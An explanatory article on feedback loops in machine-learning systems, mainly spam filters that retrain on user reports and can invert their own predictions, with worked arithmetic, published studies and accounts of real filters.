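# Feedback loops in machine-learning systems that change the behaviour they learn from

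## What is a feedback loop between a model and its users?

A feedback loop in machine learning occurs when a model's outputs affect the data it is later trained on. Spam filters, credit scores, police patrol plans and video recommendations can all create such loops, because people act on the outputs and the records of what they did become the next training set. Some loops correct a model's errors, while others make the model worse with each round of training, which can happen even when every component works as its engineers intended.

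### Once round the loop

An email filter has all the parts of such a loop. It uses a classifier, a program that sorts cases into a fixed set of classes, here spam and legitimate mail. Engineers collect past messages and label each one with the answer they take to be correct. A training procedure then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match the labels as often as possible. In use, the classifier computes a score for each new message from features such as its sender, words and links. The filter sends messages that score above a threshold to the junk folder and the rest to the inbox.

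The filter can mistakenly put a legitimate message in the junk folder (a false positive) or leave spam in the inbox (a false negative). The user may then press "report spam", move a message out of the junk folder, or, most often, do nothing. The mail provider logs these reactions, and after a week or a month its engineers train the classifier again on the log, which is called retraining. The new classifier replaces the old one and sorts the mail that arrives next, so it affects what the next log contains.

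In a hypothetical example, a spam filter sorts 1,000 messages, 400 of which are spam. It catches 360 of those, misses 40, and wrongly junks 10 of the 600 legitimate messages, so it is right on 95% of the mail. Users report 25 of the 40 spam messages in their inboxes, but hardly anyone opens the junk folder, and users recover only one of the 10 legitimate messages there. It is convenient for the engineers to assume that the filter sorted the other 974 messages correctly, labelling whatever stayed in the inbox as legitimate and whatever stayed in junk as spam. The training set then has 24 wrong labels, all of which repeat the old filter's mistakes. Measured against these labels, the old filter appears to be right on 97.4% of the mail.

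The engineers could instead discard the 974 and train a new classifier from scratch on the 26 corrections alone (error-only retraining). This avoids the false labels but can cause inversion, in which the new classifier predicts the opposite of the old one and is therefore wrong on most mail.

### Shift that would have happened anyway

Training a model assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. This assumption fails under distribution shift, when the mix of incoming cases or the relation between the features and the right answer changes. Chip Huyen's textbook chapter *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (online version, 2022) opens with a company that bought a model to forecast weekly demand for groceries. The model worked well at first, but a year later it consistently overestimated demand for some items, and the surplus expired on the shelves. Staff corrected the forecasts by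 hand until they were too bad to use.

A model can become less accurate because shoppers' habits change for reasons unrelated to its forecasts. But a forecast can also change the sales data. Suppose the model predicts low demand for oat milk, so the shop orders only ten cartons. They sell out by Tuesday, and the shop records sales of ten for the week, though thirty customers may have wanted one. The next model is then trained on that sales figure.

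There is a feedback loop only if different decisions by the model would have led to different data. Data that change for other reasons don't create a loop, however much they change. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) calls this case an "open-loop system with memory", a term from the mathematics of dynamical systems, because the training set grows and changes independently of the model's decisions.

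A wave of fake tax-refund messages every spring is ordinary shift for the email filter, and retraining on fresh mail is the right response. But when spammers misspell a word because the filter has begun to block it, the filter's own decisions have caused the change, and its next version will provoke another misspelling. Pagan and colleagues call a loop adversarial when people respond strategically to get a favourable decision, as when a loan applicant opens several credit lines to improve a credit score without becoming any better able to repay.

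### Three routes into the data

A model's decisions can reach its training data by selecting the cases, by supplying the labels, or by changing the people.

The first kind of feedback loop works through selection. A bank that lends only to applicants its model expects to repay learns whether those borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. If the model underrates people who have recently moved to the country and the bank rejects them, the bank never gets the repayment data that would reveal the error. This bias is a selection effect, because the model's decisions determine which cases anyone observes or labels. The bank's feedback is also one-sided, because it sees outcomes only when it lends. Pagan and colleagues describe the same gap in hiring, where a firm learns about the skills of only the candidates it hired, and in policing, where the data include crime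 only in neighbourhoods that officers patrol.

In self-labelling, the model's predictions become training labels, either directly or through people who followed them. A photo app suggests a name for a face, the user taps "accept" without looking closely, and the name enters the training set as though a person had identified the face. The unopened junk folder is another example. The problem is easy to miss because every case has a label, so the data look complete.

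Preference change is different again, because the labels may be accurate. If a music service plays someone a lot of jazz for several months, that person may come to want jazz. The listening record then correctly reflects what the listener wants, but the system's outputs have changed that preference. How strongly real recommenders change preferences is a difficult empirical question.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one route may do nothing for another. The bank has no outcomes for the people it refuses, so it can approve a small random share of applicants regardless of the model's decision. Engineers of online services call such a share held-out traffic. The bank can also use inverse propensity weighting, which weights each observed case by one over its probability of being observed, so that kinds of applicant it rarely approves count for more. Neither measure would help the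 photo app, because its users would accept a wrong name just as readily on a random sample of pictures. The app needs names from people who have not seen its suggestion.

Even perfect labels would not solve the problem of preference change, because they would accurately describe a taste that the service had already altered. The operator can measure the change by comparing listeners who received the recommendations with listeners who never did. To prevent it, the operator has to change what the service recommends, and that raises a question statistical methods cannot answer, which is whether the old taste or the new one should count.

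### Direct and hidden loops

*Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt*, an influential paper by Sculley, Davydov and colleagues at Google (2014), listed hidden feedback loops among the risks of building machine-learning systems quickly. The group gave a longer treatment in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015). The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor of technical debt in 1992 to describe the maintenance work that a team takes on when it moves fast. The Google group argued that machine-learning systems carry all the usual technical debt of software, plus additional debt that is hard to find because it lies in the system as a whole and not in the code. Feedback loops add what the group called analysis debt, because developers struggle to predict a model's behaviour before release if the live model will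 influence that behaviour.

The 2015 paper divides loops into direct and hidden ones. In a direct loop, a model influences the selection of its own future training data, as the bank's model does. Sculley and colleagues note that the theoretically correct tool is a bandit algorithm, which chooses some actions partly to learn from their results. Practitioners commonly use ordinary supervised learning instead, because bandit algorithms do not necessarily scale to the number of possible actions in real products. The paper's fallback is to add some randomisation or to shield part of the data from the model's influence.

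In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other through their effects on the world. For example, one program might pick the products on a web page while another picks the reviews beside them. Improving either one changes what users click, and therefore the data the other learns from. The two systems can belong to different companies. The paper's example is two investment firms whose stock-market models affect each other through the bids they place, so a bug in one changes how the other behaves.

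The 2014 paper has a smaller example, which Adrian Colyer quotes in his 2016 summary. A news site has a model that predicts each headline's click-through rate, the share of viewers who click. A second module uses the predicted rate to set the headline's font size. Larger type attracts more clicks, which raise the predicted rate and enlarge the type again, so all the site's headlines could keep growing without end. Testing either module alone would not reveal the problem. The team that owns the click model may not know that the font module exists, since other teams can often read a model's outputs from shared logs without telling anyone. Sculley and colleagues call these teams undeclared consumers.

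"Direct" and "hidden" describe whether a loop runs inside one system or through another, while the three routes describe what happens to the data at the end of the loop. The font loop is hidden, and it distorts the label because the model attributes clicks to the headline that the type size caused. Gradual loops are the hardest to detect, according to the 2015 paper, and infrequent model updates make a loop gradual. *Production ML systems*, a lesson in Google's public course, advises checking whether a model is susceptible to a loop and isolating the model if it is, which requires someone to have found the connection.

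### Loops sorted by what the decision changes

Pagan and colleagues offer a finer classification, which treats an automated decision as a chain. A person enters the system with some true attribute θ, such as the ability to repay a loan. The system has only imperfect measurements of θ: features x, such as a credit score, and later an outcome y, such as whether the loan was repaid. A learned function f turns x into a prediction, and a threshold turns the prediction into a decision d. The decision can in turn affect any link in the chain except the prediction step, which gives five loops.

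| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Nearest of the three routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who enters the system | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them, and it gets less of their speech to learn from | Selection effect |
| Individual | The true attribute θ | News recommendations shift a reader's opinion | Preference change |
| Feature | The recorded features x | A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score | None exactly |
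| ML model | Which pairs of x and y reach the training set | A lender sees repayment only from people who received loans | Selection effect |
| Outcome | The outcome y, before anyone records it | A higher interest rate, set because of a predicted default, makes default likelier | Self-labelling, in part |

The last row is only a partial fit because the default is a real event rather than a copied prediction, although the prediction helped cause it. Pagan and colleagues checked the scheme against 24 papers on feedback loops and could classify every example, though they allow that others could subdivide the scheme further. They also stress that the loops coexist, as in lending, which can contain all five at once.

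Distinguishing sampling loops from ML-model loops helps identify which gaps in the data a random trial can fill. A bank that approves a random few of the applicants it would have refused learns something about refused applicants, but nothing about people who never apply because they have heard that the bank turns down customers like them. Similarly, held-out traffic can't include users who have already left.

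### Reinforcing, counteracting and degenerate loops

A reinforcing loop amplifies a disturbance, and a counteracting one dampens it. Feedback is counteracting if an email filter becomes too lax, more spam reaches inboxes, users report more of it, and the retrained filter becomes stricter. It is reinforcing if the filter begins to junk a harmless newsletter, readers no longer see it and so don't mark it as legitimate, and the filter is retrained to treat the lack of correction as a spam label and junks similar newsletters too. *Turning Lemons into Reflux*, a collection of AI failures from the American research non-profit MITRE, describes predictive policing as reinforcing in this sense. More officers in a district produce more crime reports there, which lead the police to send more officers.

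Engineers call reinforcing loops positive and counteracting loops negative, which causes confusion because some authors use "negative" for any loop with bad results. Pagan and colleagues prefer to ask whether the system settles and, if so, whether it settles somewhere desirable. A reinforcing loop may level off, and a counteracting one may overshoot and oscillate.

Their simulations show that answering one of the two questions may not answer the other. A platform with 1,000 users recommends a single video to anyone whose predicted interest exceeds 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and retrains after each round. In one version, users who get no recommendation leave, and each replacement comes from one of two groups with a probability equal to that group's current share of users. The group with less average interest in the video shrank from 504 users to 89 after 10,000 steps and stayed there. The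 groups had started almost equal in size, so the loop created the imbalance in numbers rather than amplifying an existing one. In another version, the recommendations changed users' interests, and the population split towards the two ends of the scale. In a third, the platform began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2, and the loop removed the error because each recommendation brought in accurate new information. All three systems settled. These are toy models with hand-picked rules, so they show that loops can have these effects, but not how often real loops do.

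A feedback loop is biased if it settles with a persistent error but the model's outputs still carry information, as when a filter loses 2% of newsletters every month. A degenerate feedback loop drives the model, its data or its users towards an extreme or useless state. For example, each monthly retraining might double the share of newsletters the filter loses, until none arrive.

The term "degenerate feedback loop" became common in research on recommenders. Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, use it for a user's interests drifting without bound from where they began. Huyen's textbook introduced the phrase to engineering courses with a wider meaning. According to a reader's notes on her chapter, a loop is degenerate whenever predictions influence the feedback that shapes the next version of the model. That definition would also include the simulated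 platform that corrected its own measurement error, which is a good reason to reserve "degenerate" for loops that end in collapse or at an extreme.

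## How can a spam filter learn to invert its own predictions?

Suppose a filter sorts 10,000 messages, 4,000 of which are spam. It leaves 150 spam messages in the inbox and junks 50 legitimate ones, so it is right on 9,800 messages, or 98%. Unusually careful users find and correct all 200 mistakes. The engineers then retrain the filter on only those 200 corrections, because they assume it already handles the other 9,800 messages.

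All 200 corrections contradict the old filter. The messages it sent to the inbox are spam and those it sent to the junk folder are legitimate, so the rule "do the opposite of the old filter" fits this training set perfectly. A classifier that learns this rule and is then used on similar mail will be right on about 200 messages in 10,000 and wrong on the other 9,800.

This can happen even if the new classifier doesn't see the old filter's decisions. For example, both versions might use only one feature, whether a message links to a recently registered website.

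| | Legitimate | Spam | Old filter's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to a new website | 50 | 3,850 | Junk |
| No such link | 5,950 | 150 | Inbox |

The old filter uses this feature as well as possible. But the corrections consist of 50 messages with a link to a new website, all legitimate, and 150 without one, all spam. Anyone who saw only those 200 messages would conclude that such links are a sign of legitimate mail.

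The usual check before release wouldn't catch the mistake if the engineers ran it only on corrections. If they trained on 150 of the corrections and tested on the other 50, for example, the new classifier would score 100% and the old filter 0%, so the new one would appear far better.

### The two-step cycle

Once the inverted filter is live, users find 3,850 spam messages in their inboxes and 5,950 legitimate ones in their junk folders. Suppose they correct all 9,800, and the engineers again train a new classifier from scratch on only the corrections. Every correction contradicts the inverted filter, so the new classifier learns to reverse that filter's predictions and reproduces the original filter.

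The original filter then makes the same 200 mistakes, and the next retraining inverts it again. Accuracy alternates between 98% and 2% for as long as the engineers repeat the procedure. They never make progress on the 200 hard messages, because the version that sorts those correctly gets everything else wrong.

### Why the corrections favour the opposite rule

The old filter predicts h(x) for a message with features x and true label y, where 1 means spam and 0 means legitimate mail. When the prediction is wrong, y must equal 1 − h(x), because there are only two classes. Among errors, the opposite prediction is therefore right with probability 1.

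Statisticians call a learning method consistent if its predictions approach the best possible ones for its training distribution as the data grow. Retraining only on h's errors changes that distribution to one in which the opposite of h's prediction is always right. A consistent learner will therefore invert h's predictions wherever errors occur, and collecting more corrections makes this more likely.

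The argument that a filter will invert its predictions works only when there are two classes. If a filter sorts mail into personal, promotional and spam, an error rules out one class but leaves two possible. A model trained only on errors will still learn to avoid its old answer on every message, but there is no single opposite answer to replace it.

The argument also has a gap when the features determine the label exactly. They don't in the link example, because legitimate and spam messages can have identical features. With richer features, a true rule may sort all 10,000 messages correctly, and that rule fits the 200 corrections as well as the inverted one does. Inverting h on the messages it got wrong is then what the engineers want, and the damage comes from how the learner extrapolates to the other 9,800.

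Suppose all 150 missed spam messages came from one campaign that put its text inside an image, and no legitimate message did so. A decision tree, which classifies by a sequence of yes-or-no questions, could fit all 200 corrections by asking only whether the text is inside an image. It would junk that campaign and deliver everything else, including the other 3,850 spam messages. It would be right on 6,150 of the 10,000 messages, so it would neither invert the original filter's predictions nor classify every message correctly.

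There is some reason to expect a learner to find the inverted rule, though, because almost any type of model that can represent a filter can represent its opposite just as easily. A linear classifier adds up weighted features, so reversing the sign of every weight reverses every decision. Swapping the labels at the ends of a decision tree's branches has the same effect. The true rule may be far more complicated, or the model may be unable to represent it at all, which may be why the old filter made those errors.

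### How many correct cases prevent inversion?

The obvious fix is to put some correctly sorted mail back into the training set. The amount needed depends on how often the old filter was wrong.

Take a region of messages that look alike to the classifier, all of which the old filter sorts the same way, and let e be its error rate there. The engineers keep each wrongly sorted message with probability r and each correctly sorted one with probability p. Out of N messages, the training set will contain on average N·r·e that contradict the old decision and N·p·(1 − e) that support it. A learner that follows the majority reverses the old decision when

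r·e > p(1 − e), or equivalently p/r < e/(1 − e).

If the engineers keep every error (r = 1) and e is 0.02, the region inverts when p is below 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. At e = 0.2 it inverts when p is below 0.25, so hard regions invert first. Adding a random 10% of the correctly sorted mail protects every region where the old filter was right more than about 91% of the time, but the rest invert. Because most mail is easy, overall accuracy could still look acceptable.

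Only the ratio of p to r matters. If users report half of the mistakes, r falls to 0.5, and the range of p that causes wrong reversals shrinks by half. When p equals r, the sample contains right and wrong decisions in their true proportions, so the rule reverses a decision only when it should, which is when e exceeds 0.5.

In the link example, the table's error rates are about 1.3% for the row with the link and 2.5% for the row without it, so the thresholds for p are about 0.013 and 0.025. Something odd happens when p is between these thresholds.

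| Share of correct mail kept | With link: legitimate vs spam | Without link: legitimate vs spam | New filter | Right out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 vs 0 | 0 vs 150 | Inverted | 200 |
| 1% | 50 vs 38.5 | 59.5 vs 150 | Inverted | 200 |
| 2% | 50 vs 77 | 119 vs 150 | Junks everything | 4,000 |
| 3% | 50 vs 115.5 | 178.5 vs 150 | Same as the original | 9,800 |

At 2%, only the decision for messages without the link has flipped, so the new filter sends all mail to the junk folder.

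The threshold is a special case of a formula in statistics. Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, studied how to fit a classifier to a deliberately biased subsample of a very large data set. They work with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of spam divided by the probability of legitimate mail, so that a positive value means spam is likelier. If f(x) is the log-odds in the full data and a(x, y) is the probability of keeping a message with features x and label y, the log-odds in the subsample are

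g(x) = f(x) + b(x), where b(x) = log[a(x, 1)/a(x, 0)].

When the old filter predicts spam, f(x) is log[(1 − e)/e] and b(x) is log(p/r). The new filter predicts legitimate mail if the sum of these two terms is negative, which happens exactly when r·e exceeds p(1 − e).

Anyone who knows b(x) can reverse its effect by subtracting it. Fithian and Hastie keep each case with a probability equal to the one the old model gives the opposite label. If the old model gives a message a 98% chance of being spam, they keep it with probability 0.02 if it is spam and 0.98 if it is legitimate. If the 98% is accurate, 100 such messages yield on average 1.96 spam and 1.96 legitimate ones, so the labels in the subsample are close to coin tosses. A model trained on the subsample alone would be useless, so the procedure adds the old model's parameters to the new ones to restore what the sampling removed.

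When engineers refit a classifier every day, they recommend using yesterday's model as the old one, which makes the method a legitimate way to retrain mostly on examples the old model predicted badly. If the old model is good and independent of the new data, and the classifier has the right mathematical form, the estimates have exactly twice the variance that the full data would give, however small the subsample. Retraining only on errors can't be corrected in this way, because p = 0 makes the shift b(x) infinite. Inverse propensity weighting also fails, because no weight can restore cases that had no chance of entering the sample.

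A milder bias can also reverse a conclusion, even after a standard correction. In an invented example from the same paper, eating oatmeal raises the risk of a rare disease for people with a family history of it and lowers the risk for everyone else. In a model with a single oatmeal effect for everyone, oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by about 4. When the researcher samples equal numbers of sick and healthy people and adjusts the baseline risk in the usual way, oatmeal multiplies the odds by about 0.44 in the same model. The sampling gives people without a family history more influence, so the single estimate moves towards the effect oatmeal has on them.

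### When nobody opens the junk folder

The two-step cycle depends on users correcting mistakes in both folders. Suppose they did so in the first month but have since stopped opening the junk folder. After the inversion, their inboxes contain 3,850 spam messages and 50 legitimate ones, and the junk folder holds 5,950 legitimate messages. They report only the 3,850 spam messages because they never see the legitimate ones in the junk folder.

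The next training set then consists of 3,850 messages, all labelled spam. The simplest rule that fits them is that everything is spam, so the next filter junks all 10,000 messages. It is right on 4,000 of them, up from the inverted filter's 200, but the loop can't recover because nothing reaches the inbox for users to report, which leaves the engineers with no errors to train on. If users had ignored the junk folder from the start, the first retraining would have used only the 150 reports of missed spam, and the filter would have reached the same state one round sooner.

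In practice, people with empty inboxes complain, but their complaints come from outside the feedback loop. The number of user reports of spam would fall to zero, which would look better than ever. Some training software rejects data that contains only one class, and that error would be a useful warning here.

### Why learning from mistakes usually works

None of this means that a model shouldn't learn from its mistakes. The perceptron, a classifier that Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958, changes only when it makes one. It keeps a list of weights w, one per feature, and predicts from the sign of w·x, the weighted sum of the features. With labels y of +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, a mistake on a message x leads to the update

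w ← w + y·x.

A perceptron leaves its weights unchanged when it sorts a message correctly. It can skip these messages because its updates start from the current weights, which already reflect them. Retraining from scratch on errors alone discards both the old weights and the correctly sorted messages.

Albert Novikoff proved in 1962 that the perceptron's mistakes are limited in number if some set of weights separates the two classes. Let R be the length of the longest feature vector. Let u be a set of weights of length 1 that puts every message on the correct side with a margin of at least γ, so that y(u·x) ≥ γ. Starting from zero, every update increases u·w by at least γ, so after M mistakes the length of w is at least Mγ. Each update also adds at most R² to the squared length of w, because the perceptron makes it only when w and y·x point in opposing directions or at right angles. The length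 is therefore at most R√M. Together these give Mγ ≤ R√M, or

M ≤ (R/γ)².

With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, no matter how many messages it classifies.

The guarantee does not hold when no weights separate the classes, as in the link example. If the feature is +1 for a link and −1 for no link, and the perceptron has one weight, that weight is positive when the filter works. Both kinds of error, on a legitimate message with a link and on a spam message without one, lower the weight by 1. Once the weight falls to 0.5, one more mistake makes it negative and inverts the filter's predictions.

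The inversion doesn't last, because the inverted filter gets 98% of messages wrong, so the next message will almost certainly lead to a correction that pushes the weight back up. Over time the filter is inverted for about 2% of messages and its error rate is 3.9%, against 2% for a filter that never changed. That assumes users correct each mistake before the next message arrives. If the provider instead applied each month's corrections in one batch, a weight of 0.5 would fall to −199.5 and the filter would stay inverted for a month. That month's 9,800 corrections would then raise the weight to 9,600.5, and ordinary errors would take 49 months to make it negative again. This incremental version is therefore inverted for one month in 50, compared with one month in two for error-only retraining.

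Neural networks normally adjust their parameters after every training example, including those they classified correctly. Pache and van Rossum (2026), in *Mistake gating leads to energy and memory efficient continual learning*, tested the perceptron's principle on larger models by skipping the adjustment when the answer was right. They wanted fewer updates because they were interested in why animals can learn without using much energy.

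On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a small network that updated only on current mistakes soon classified every training image correctly. But it did less well on new images, and at low learning rates, where each update is small, it never reached the highest accuracies. The network stopped adjusting as soon as an image was barely on the correct side of the boundary between two digits, so a slight change in the image could cause an error. Pache and van Rossum fixed this by updating on any image the network had ever got wrong, even if the network now classified it correctly. This version matched ordinary training with 50% to 80% fewer updates in most of their tests. On an extended set with 240,000 training images, it reached 98% accuracy with 12% of the usual number of updates.

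The savings disappeared when a larger network learned from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. The network misclassified nearly every image in the early rounds, so the rule skipped almost nothing. When the researchers first trained the network on seven categories and then added the other three, the rule roughly halved the updates needed for the new categories, as long as they froze part of the network.

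In these experiments, the network keeps classifying every image on each pass through the data, and the correct label is always available to check its answer. If an update makes the network misclassify an image it used to get right, the next pass reveals the error and training corrects it. In an email service, a deployed filter's mistake is corrected this way only if a user notices the message and reports it.

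### Keeping the old model, or the old data

Boosting comes closer to error-only retraining, because it trains a sequence of new classifiers and directs each one at its predecessors' errors. The building block is a weak learner, which University of Toronto's *Ensembles II*, a set of lecture slides, defines informally as one that does slightly better than chance, such as being right 60% of the time. AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire developed in the 1990s, is the best-known method. It gives all training cases equal weight at first and trains a classifier. If that classifier's weighted error rate is ε, it receives a vote of

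α = ½ ln[(1 − ε)/ε].

AdaBoost then multiplies the weight of each misclassified case by e^α (e is the base of natural logarithms) and divides the weight of every other case by the same number. It trains the next classifier on the reweighted data, and the final prediction is the weighted vote of all the classifiers.

For the old spam filter, ε is 0.02, so α ≈ 1.95 and e^α = 7. Each of the 200 errors therefore ends up with 49 times the weight of a correctly sorted message. Since 200 × 49 = 9,800, the errors now have the same total weight as the 9,800 correctly sorted messages, and "do the opposite" is right on exactly half of the total weight. AdaBoost always increases the weight of the errors to this point. The ratio of 1 to 49 is the inversion threshold of 0.0204 from the earlier calculation.

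At that balance, the prediction for an individual region can still flip. In the link example, a second classifier does best on the reweighted data by calling everything spam, with a weighted error rate of about 43%. Deployed alone, it would send all mail to the spam folder. In AdaBoost, it has a vote of 0.14 against the original filter's 1.95, so the original decides every message. Emphasising mistakes is much less dangerous if the new classifier votes alongside the old one than if it replaces it.

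Some engineers keep the old data and add the errors to it. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses this in a setting called dynamic benchmarking, where people search for cases that the current model gets wrong and add them to the training set for the next. It assumes that these people can find every kind of error, and that training always produces a model with an error rate of at most ε on whatever mixture of data is used.

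If training were perfect and a perfect rule existed, three rounds would be enough. Each new model would correctly classify every case that an earlier one got wrong, so no two models would share a mistake, and a majority vote of the three would always be correct. With imperfect training, three rounds reduce the error of the vote to the order of ε² if the initial data resemble the real cases closely enough. Shirali and colleagues proved that further rounds do not necessarily improve on this. In their worst case, the error never falls below ε²/8, because later models get cases wrong that earlier ones got right. In their simulations on CIFAR-10 and a language data set, the error also levelled off above zero, even though a perfect solution existed.

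Noisy labels make the problem worse. If the labels for a small share of cases are effectively random, no model can predict them, so these cases keep appearing among the errors and take up more and more of the training set. They eventually make up a substantial fraction of it if their share of all cases is larger than ε. Newsletters that some recipients want and others report as spam are a likely example. A filter trained on a mixture of old mail and new errors won't invert all its predictions, but these newsletters may take up much of its training.

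*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes another form of the danger of discarding correct cases. The paper trains models one after another so that later ones compensate for the errors of earlier ones. It criticises an earlier method that removed cases from the training set at each step, because the shrinking sample encouraged models to rely on accidental patterns. The paper's own method gives extra weight to a previous model's errors but always keeps some weight on the original task.

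### Has it happened to a real filter?

The 10,000-message example is hypothetical, and there seems to be no published account of a deployed filter that inverted completely. That is weak evidence about how often it happens, since companies rarely publish their failed releases. But complete inversion is probably rare, because any test on a random sample of ordinary mail would expose it within minutes, and large providers don't train on corrections alone. *The War Against Spam*, a 2007 workshop paper by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, explains that Gmail's users label only its errors, so the team has to find correctly sorted messages for training by other means.

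Small open-source filters did learn from errors alone, with good results. Cormack and Mojdeh, in *Autonomous Personal Filtering Improves Global Spam Filter Performance*, list "train on error" among the strategies that their developers adopted. One of these developers, Bill Yerazunis, described his routine for the CRM114 filter in a 2002 mailing-list message, *CRM114 in November breaks 99.9%*. He read all his mail, including spam, and trained each misclassified message into the existing filter as he found it. He reported that errors became rare after a couple of days and that only four spam messages got through in all of November, two of which he considered worth training on. Like the perceptron, his filter retained what it had learned, and he saw its mistakes because he read both folders.

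The closest documented case to an inversion affected a single kind of message. Tim Peters, a developer of the SpamBayes filter, missed a work email from a colleague because the filter had given it the highest possible spam score. The email was a statistics report containing about 100 kilobytes of whole numbers and hardly any English. Peters (2003), in *A spectacular false positive*, counted about six strong clues that the message was legitimate, all from the sender's details, and about 140 that it was spam. Most of the 140 were numbers that had appeared in only one earlier training message, which was spam. After he trained the filter on the report as legitimate mail, the next similar report received the lowest possible spam score.

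The new score was correct, but Peters blamed training only on mistakes for making the filter so easy to reverse. He is a programmer, and a number such as 16384, a power of two, would have appeared in plenty of his legitimate mail. The filter had never trained on that mail because it had never misclassified it, so a single spam message was enough to make the number count as evidence of spam, and a single correction was enough to reverse that. He added that spammers could now get past his filter by filling a short message with random whole numbers.

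## What goes wrong in real spam filters that learn from user reports?

Bill Yerazunis could train his filter on its errors alone because he read every message, including the spam, but most people don't. In their 2007 account of Gmail, Taylor and colleagues wrote that many users rarely or never reported spam, and that a large number hardly ever looked in the spam folder for legitimate mail. People who downloaded their messages to another program didn't see Gmail's report button.

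It is hard to say how many people check their spam folders. Virus Bulletin's *More than 50% of users regularly double-check for false positive spam filtering* (2008) reports a poll of more than 1,000 visitors to a computer-security site, in which 52% said they regularly checked their spam folder and 12% said they never did. Visitors to such a site are probably more careful than most people, and even people who check regularly can miss a misfiled message in a crowded folder. Taylor and colleagues took the rarity of checking as a sign that Gmail's filter was precise. That is plausible, since people who keep losing mail will start to look for it, but people who never open the folder may not know they are missing anything.

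### Silence as a label

Suppose 1,000 copies of a new spam message reach inboxes and 300 recipients report it. If the engineers treat unreported copies as legitimate, the training set gains 700 copies labelled legitimate and 300 labelled spam. The copies are nearly identical, so a classifier can't separate the two groups and learns that the message is probably legitimate. The next version of the filter delivers the message again, and if 30% of recipients report it, retraining on the new labels reinforces the mistake.

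Taylor and colleagues warned of this outcome whenever fewer than half the recipients label a new kind of spam. Larger services have the same problem. At the same reporting rate, a million copies produce 700,000 wrong labels. The problem is worse in the junk folder. If the filter junks 1,000 copies of a legitimate newsletter and 20 people move theirs back to the inbox, 98% of the resulting labels are wrong.

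The engineers could give each report three times the weight of a silence, so that the 300 reports outweigh the 700 silences by 900 to 700. But a newsletter that 30% of its recipients consider spam would produce the same 300 reports, even though the other 700 people want it. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) uses "gray mail" for messages that people could reasonably classify differently. It analysed a large collection of real email and found that even an optimal filter would do badly on gray mail unless it took individual preferences into account. A global filter caught up to 40% more spam with a simple model of each user added.

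Gmail's sender reputations could also reinforce the filter's mistakes. The service counted the spam and legitimate mail from each sender, using both user reports and the filter's own classifications. It then immediately labelled mail from senders with very low reputations as spam. If the filter repeatedly marked a legitimate sender's mail as spam, the sender's reputation could fall and cause more of its mail to be marked as spam, unless enough recipients clicked "Not Spam". Taylor and colleagues don't report any legitimate senders getting stuck this way.

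### Keep the unreported mail or discard it?

Training a filter from scratch on only the reported mail risks teaching it to swap spam and legitimate mail. But if unreported mail is counted as correctly classified, the filter's unnoticed errors become training labels. For the spam campaign alone, discarding unreported mail would work well, because all 300 reports are correct.

Gmail's team used heuristics to choose which unreported messages to train on. They also used semi-supervised learning, which combines a small labelled set with a much larger unlabelled one. Open-source filters of the period took simpler approaches. In *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, Cormack and Lynam compared several of them on 49,086 messages that one person received between August 2003 and March 2004. They trained Yerazunis's CRM114 only on the messages it misclassified, as its documentation advised. DSPAM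 trained itself on every verdict immediately, and reversed that training if the user corrected the verdict.

CRM114 missed 0.99% of the spam but junked 3.26% of the legitimate mail, including 135 personal messages. DSPAM missed 1.98% of the spam and junked 1.28% of the legitimate mail. The two programs differed in too many other ways for this to be a fair test of their training rules. The experiment also simulated a user who corrected every mistake immediately, so the absence of a correction meant that the filter was right.

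Cormack and Lynam's tests of a third filter, SpamAssassin, give a better idea of what happens without corrections. SpamAssassin combines fixed, handwritten rules with a component that learns.

| How the learning component was trained | Spam missed | Legitimate mail junked |
|---|---|---|
| On correct labels | 1.51% | 0.07% |
| On SpamAssassin's own verdicts, uncorrected | 8.11% | 0.11% |
| Not at all (rules only) | 9.49% | 0.19% |

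SpamAssassin missed more than five times as much spam without corrections than with them, but it still did better than the rules alone. Its rate of missed spam fell from 18.0% at the start to 2.7% at the end, according to the researchers' fitted curves, while the rate for the rules alone rose from 7.7% to 11.4% as the spam became harder to recognise. The fixed rules probably helped keep the loop stable, because they contributed to every verdict and the learning component couldn't change them.

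A filter copies the errors in its labels only if it can find a pattern in them. Cormack and Mojdeh trained new filters on the verdicts of existing ones, with no human labels. One of the existing filters, a commercial plugin, recognised spam by comparing each message with messages that people had already reported. It missed 6.64% of the spam. A naive Bayes filter, which adds up the evidence from each word or fragment of text, missed only 0.29% at the same false positive rate after training on the plugin's verdicts. The plugin's errors depended on what other people had reported, so they were effectively random noise for a filter that used only the text.

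The method failed when SpamAssassin, whose rules look for patterns in the text, supplied the labels. SpamAssassin missed 16.70% of the spam, the naive Bayes filter that learned from it missed 18.86%, and a logistic regression filter missed 31.36%. A filter that trains on its own verdicts is particularly at risk of this failure, because it uses the same features that led to the errors.

### A folder for uncertain mail

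SpamBayes gave each message a score from 0 to 1 and had a third folder for "unsure" messages, which by default were those scoring between 0.20 and 0.90 (Meyer, 2005, *A TREC along the Spam Track with SpamBayes*). Between 1% and 5% of mail typically ended up there. People were more willing to look through this small folder than a full spam folder, and more likely to notice a legitimate message in it. The project recommended training on errors and on the unsure messages, so users also labelled some mail that the filter had not got wrong.

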